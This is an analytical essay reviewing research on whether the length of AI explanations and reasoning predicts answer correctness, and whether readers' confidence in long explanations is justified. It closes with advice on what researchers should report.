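Steyvers and colleagues showed each question about equally often in every style, so long explanations were as common for wrong answers as for right ones. The likelihood ratio for length was therefore 1, as it is in any experiment that assigns length without regard to correctness. A participant who became more confident because of the word count alone was making an error, regardless of the effect on calibration. Participants could still learn something from the content of the explanations.

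But participants couldn't tell from a single explanation that the researchers had balanced the lengths. They may have been applying a habit that works well elsewhere. A reader who always reports 69% after a long explanation and 50% after a short one improves their Brier score by 0.009, compared with reporting 60% every time, if the ratio really is 1.5. In a balanced experiment, the habit worsens the score by the same amount. Where the ratio is 0.67, it worsens the score by 0.028, about three times the improvement at 1.5.

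### How people judge what others know

One place the habit could come from is conversation with other people. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, asked 100 people trivia questions on topics such as basketball and classic rock, and had them describe pictures related to those topics. Another 160 people read two of these people's descriptions of the same pictures and chose the one who would do better on the trivia. (Steyvers was one of the researchers.)

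The judges were right 65% of the time with one description from each person, and 74% with 12. The latter is close to the best anyone could expect, since someone who knew how both people did on half the questions could predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

Specific detail was a good sign of how much people knew. Naming Stephen King in a photograph counted as a specific statement, while mentioning someone's long hair did not. People who got more than 90% of the trivia right made 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for people who got less than half right. Word count was a much poorer guide. Its correlation with knowledge was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for specific statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.53 is almost no evidence either way. People did write slightly more about the topics they had picked as their strongest (9.9 words against 8.8). However,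 the descriptions had a median of seven words, which is far shorter than most AI explanations.

Bower and colleagues also estimated that one more true statement multiplied by about 1.25 the odds that its writer was the more knowledgeable of the two, while one more false statement left the odds almost unchanged. Judges at every level of knowledge gave credit for true statements, and those who knew little about the topic also gave some credit for false ones. For a judge who got half the trivia right, a true statement multiplied the odds of choosing its writer by 1.38 and a false one by 1.15. For a judge who got 90% right, a false statement made no difference. Bower and colleagues describe a penalty for false statements, but this looks more like withholding credit. The figure for the less knowledgeable judges is uncertain because the regression assumes that the discount for false statements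 grows in proportion to knowledge.

Giving credit for every detail did these judges little harm, because only about 14% of the specific statements were false. People who don't know a subject usually have few details to offer. A language model can offer many details even when it is wrong, and Kim and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT justified its wrong answers as well as its right ones. So the habit of trusting detail could easily fail with AI even if it works with people. Bower and colleagues did not test whether people apply this habit to AI, and they mainly found a response to detail, which is content, rather than to length.

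### Do AI systems write more when they are right?

Among short factual answers, longer ones are usually less likely to be right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a test in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered three sets of factual questions "as briefly as possible", and their wrong answers tended to be longer. Length alone identified wrong answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73 when the prompt included sample answers, and 0.62 to 0.69 when it did not. If lengths roughly follow bell curves and we call the upper half long, a right answer is about 0.5 to 0.7 times as likely to be long as a wrong one. If an answer had a 60% chance of being right, learning that it was long would lower that chance to between 43% and 52%.

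Refusals alone don't seem to explain this. Length did best, with an AUC of 0.73, on trivia questions where Mistral had sample answers, and Mistral refused only 11 of those 3,842 questions. Refusals could still contribute elsewhere, because the test counted them as wrong and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than a name. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one set.

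Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found a similar pattern in 14 older models. They asked the models for a single phrase where possible, used questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens, and counted anything longer as verbose. Verbose answers contained less of the correct answer, by 12 percentage points on average. The gap reached 27.6 points for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. Verbose answers did better in seven of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Claude 3 Haiku's, for example, were 9 points better on questions that required combining information from long texts. Zhang and colleagues link verbosity to uncertainty, which may lead a model to repeat the question or list several candidate answers.

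In both studies, the model's answers included extra words that it had been told to leave out. The length of an explanation that a user has asked for may not indicate uncertainty in the same way.

Longer responses look less bad on multiple-choice questions. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median response had 280 tokens when the answer was correct and 256 when it was wrong. When the models also received a report with relevant reference material, the medians were 660 and 668. The AUCs for length as a predictor of correctness are about 0.52 and 0.50, so a reader would have gained practically nothing from looking at length. But these figures pool all the models and could hide opposite patterns in different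 ones.

#### Comparing systems instead of answers

Models that write more can also be more accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between how much a model writes and how often it fully answers legal research questions. Someone who reads answers from many models without knowing which model wrote each one might therefore do well to prefer the longer ones. The correlation would not help someone who uses one model decide which of its answers to trust.

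Even across systems, the correlation between length and accuracy has a clear exception. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, about 2,320. Expert reference answers averaged 536 words. Most of the models' extra text was headings, background and undisputed points, so the correlation probably reflects the abilities of the models that write more rather than any benefit of the added words.

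#### When writing more improves the answer

Extra words can make an answer more accurate if the model works it out as it writes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports an experiment in which users challenged a model's answers and researchers limited the length of its reply. The small model Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to MMLU questions when limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% when limited to 1,024. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found that asking for a complete explanation raised 38 models' accuracy on graduate economics problems by about 6 percentage points.

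Writing a longer explanation could not have improved the answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, because the model had already chosen its answer when it wrote the explanation. It can help when a chatbot reasons in front of the user before reaching a conclusion, and readers who have used such a chatbot may have learned that fuller replies are better.

But even when writing more makes a model more accurate, its longer replies are not always more accurate than its shorter ones. A model may write more when a problem is hard for it, so its longest replies can be its least accurate, even though cutting them short would make them worse. The presence of an explanation can also be a poor sign of accuracy. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each economics problem, which lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% when the prompt asked for an explanation. The share of responses that contained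 an explanation fell only from 93.2% to 92.4%.

### Reasoning that readers may never see

Much of the research on length and correctness concerns the reasoning a model generates before its reply. Chat products often hide or summarise this reasoning, so its length can differ from that of the explanation a user reads. For example, a model might generate 8,000 tokens of reasoning and then explain its answer in 50 words.

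Models' reasoning is usually longer when their answers are wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this for nearly all the models it covers, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports it for the ten best models on a set of chemistry problems. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses to mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000.

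Difficulty is a confounder, because hard problems take more reasoning and produce more errors. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for this by comparing ten attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts were still longer, by about 5,500 tokens for one small model and 5,900 for another. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) adjusts for difficulty statistically. The models it tested had to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. Doubling the length of the output, including the reasoning, was associated with 44% lower odds of success.

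Misleading information can also make a model write more. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, added false background facts to science questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in its reasoning mode fell from 96% to between 77% and 80%, and its responses were much longer than when the added facts were helpful. The comparison is between sets of questions, so it does not show that the wrong answers within each set were the long ones.

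Models do not always produce more tokens when they are wrong. On the difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no clear difference in length between right and wrong answers, but GPT-5 produced more tokens when it was right (8,807 against 5,532), as did Qwen3-32B (10,931 against 6,570). For these two models, giving up early may be the more common failure on such questions.

Some of the evidence is also weak. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for correct ones, and proposes 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for trusting an answer. The reported test statistics imply that only about seven answers were wrong, which is far too few to set a threshold.

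These results apply directly to readers who see the full reasoning, as one group in Palod and colleagues' experiment did. They would often do better to treat great length as a warning. For the explanations most people read, the radiology figures are more relevant, and they suggest that length is nearly useless as a sign of accuracy.

### What to report with a length effect

A researcher who finds that longer explanations raise confidence should also report how length relates to correctness in the explanations readers normally see. This requires a sample of explanations the model wrote without instructions about length, for questions like those its users ask. The researcher can then count the words in each visible explanation and report what share of correct answers and what share of wrong answers had long explanations.

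We can judge whether readers respond too strongly to length by comparing the shares of correct and wrong answers that normally come with long explanations. Suppose readers are 60% confident in answers with short explanations, and 60% of those answers are correct, but readers are 70% confident in answers with long ones. If 52% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones normally come with long explanations, confidence should rise only to about 64%. Roughly 4 of the 10 points would then be justified in ordinary use, and the other 6 would be an overreaction. If the shares were 40% and 60%, confidence should fall to 40%, so the whole rise would be a mistake.

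The shares need to be calculated separately for each model and type of question, because pooling can create a link between length and correctness that no single model shows, or hide one that exists. They also need confidence intervals, which will be wide if the model makes few errors. Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment already has suitable texts, since it used each model's ordinary explanations. But it included unusually many questions on which the models were unsure, so the link might differ in everyday use.
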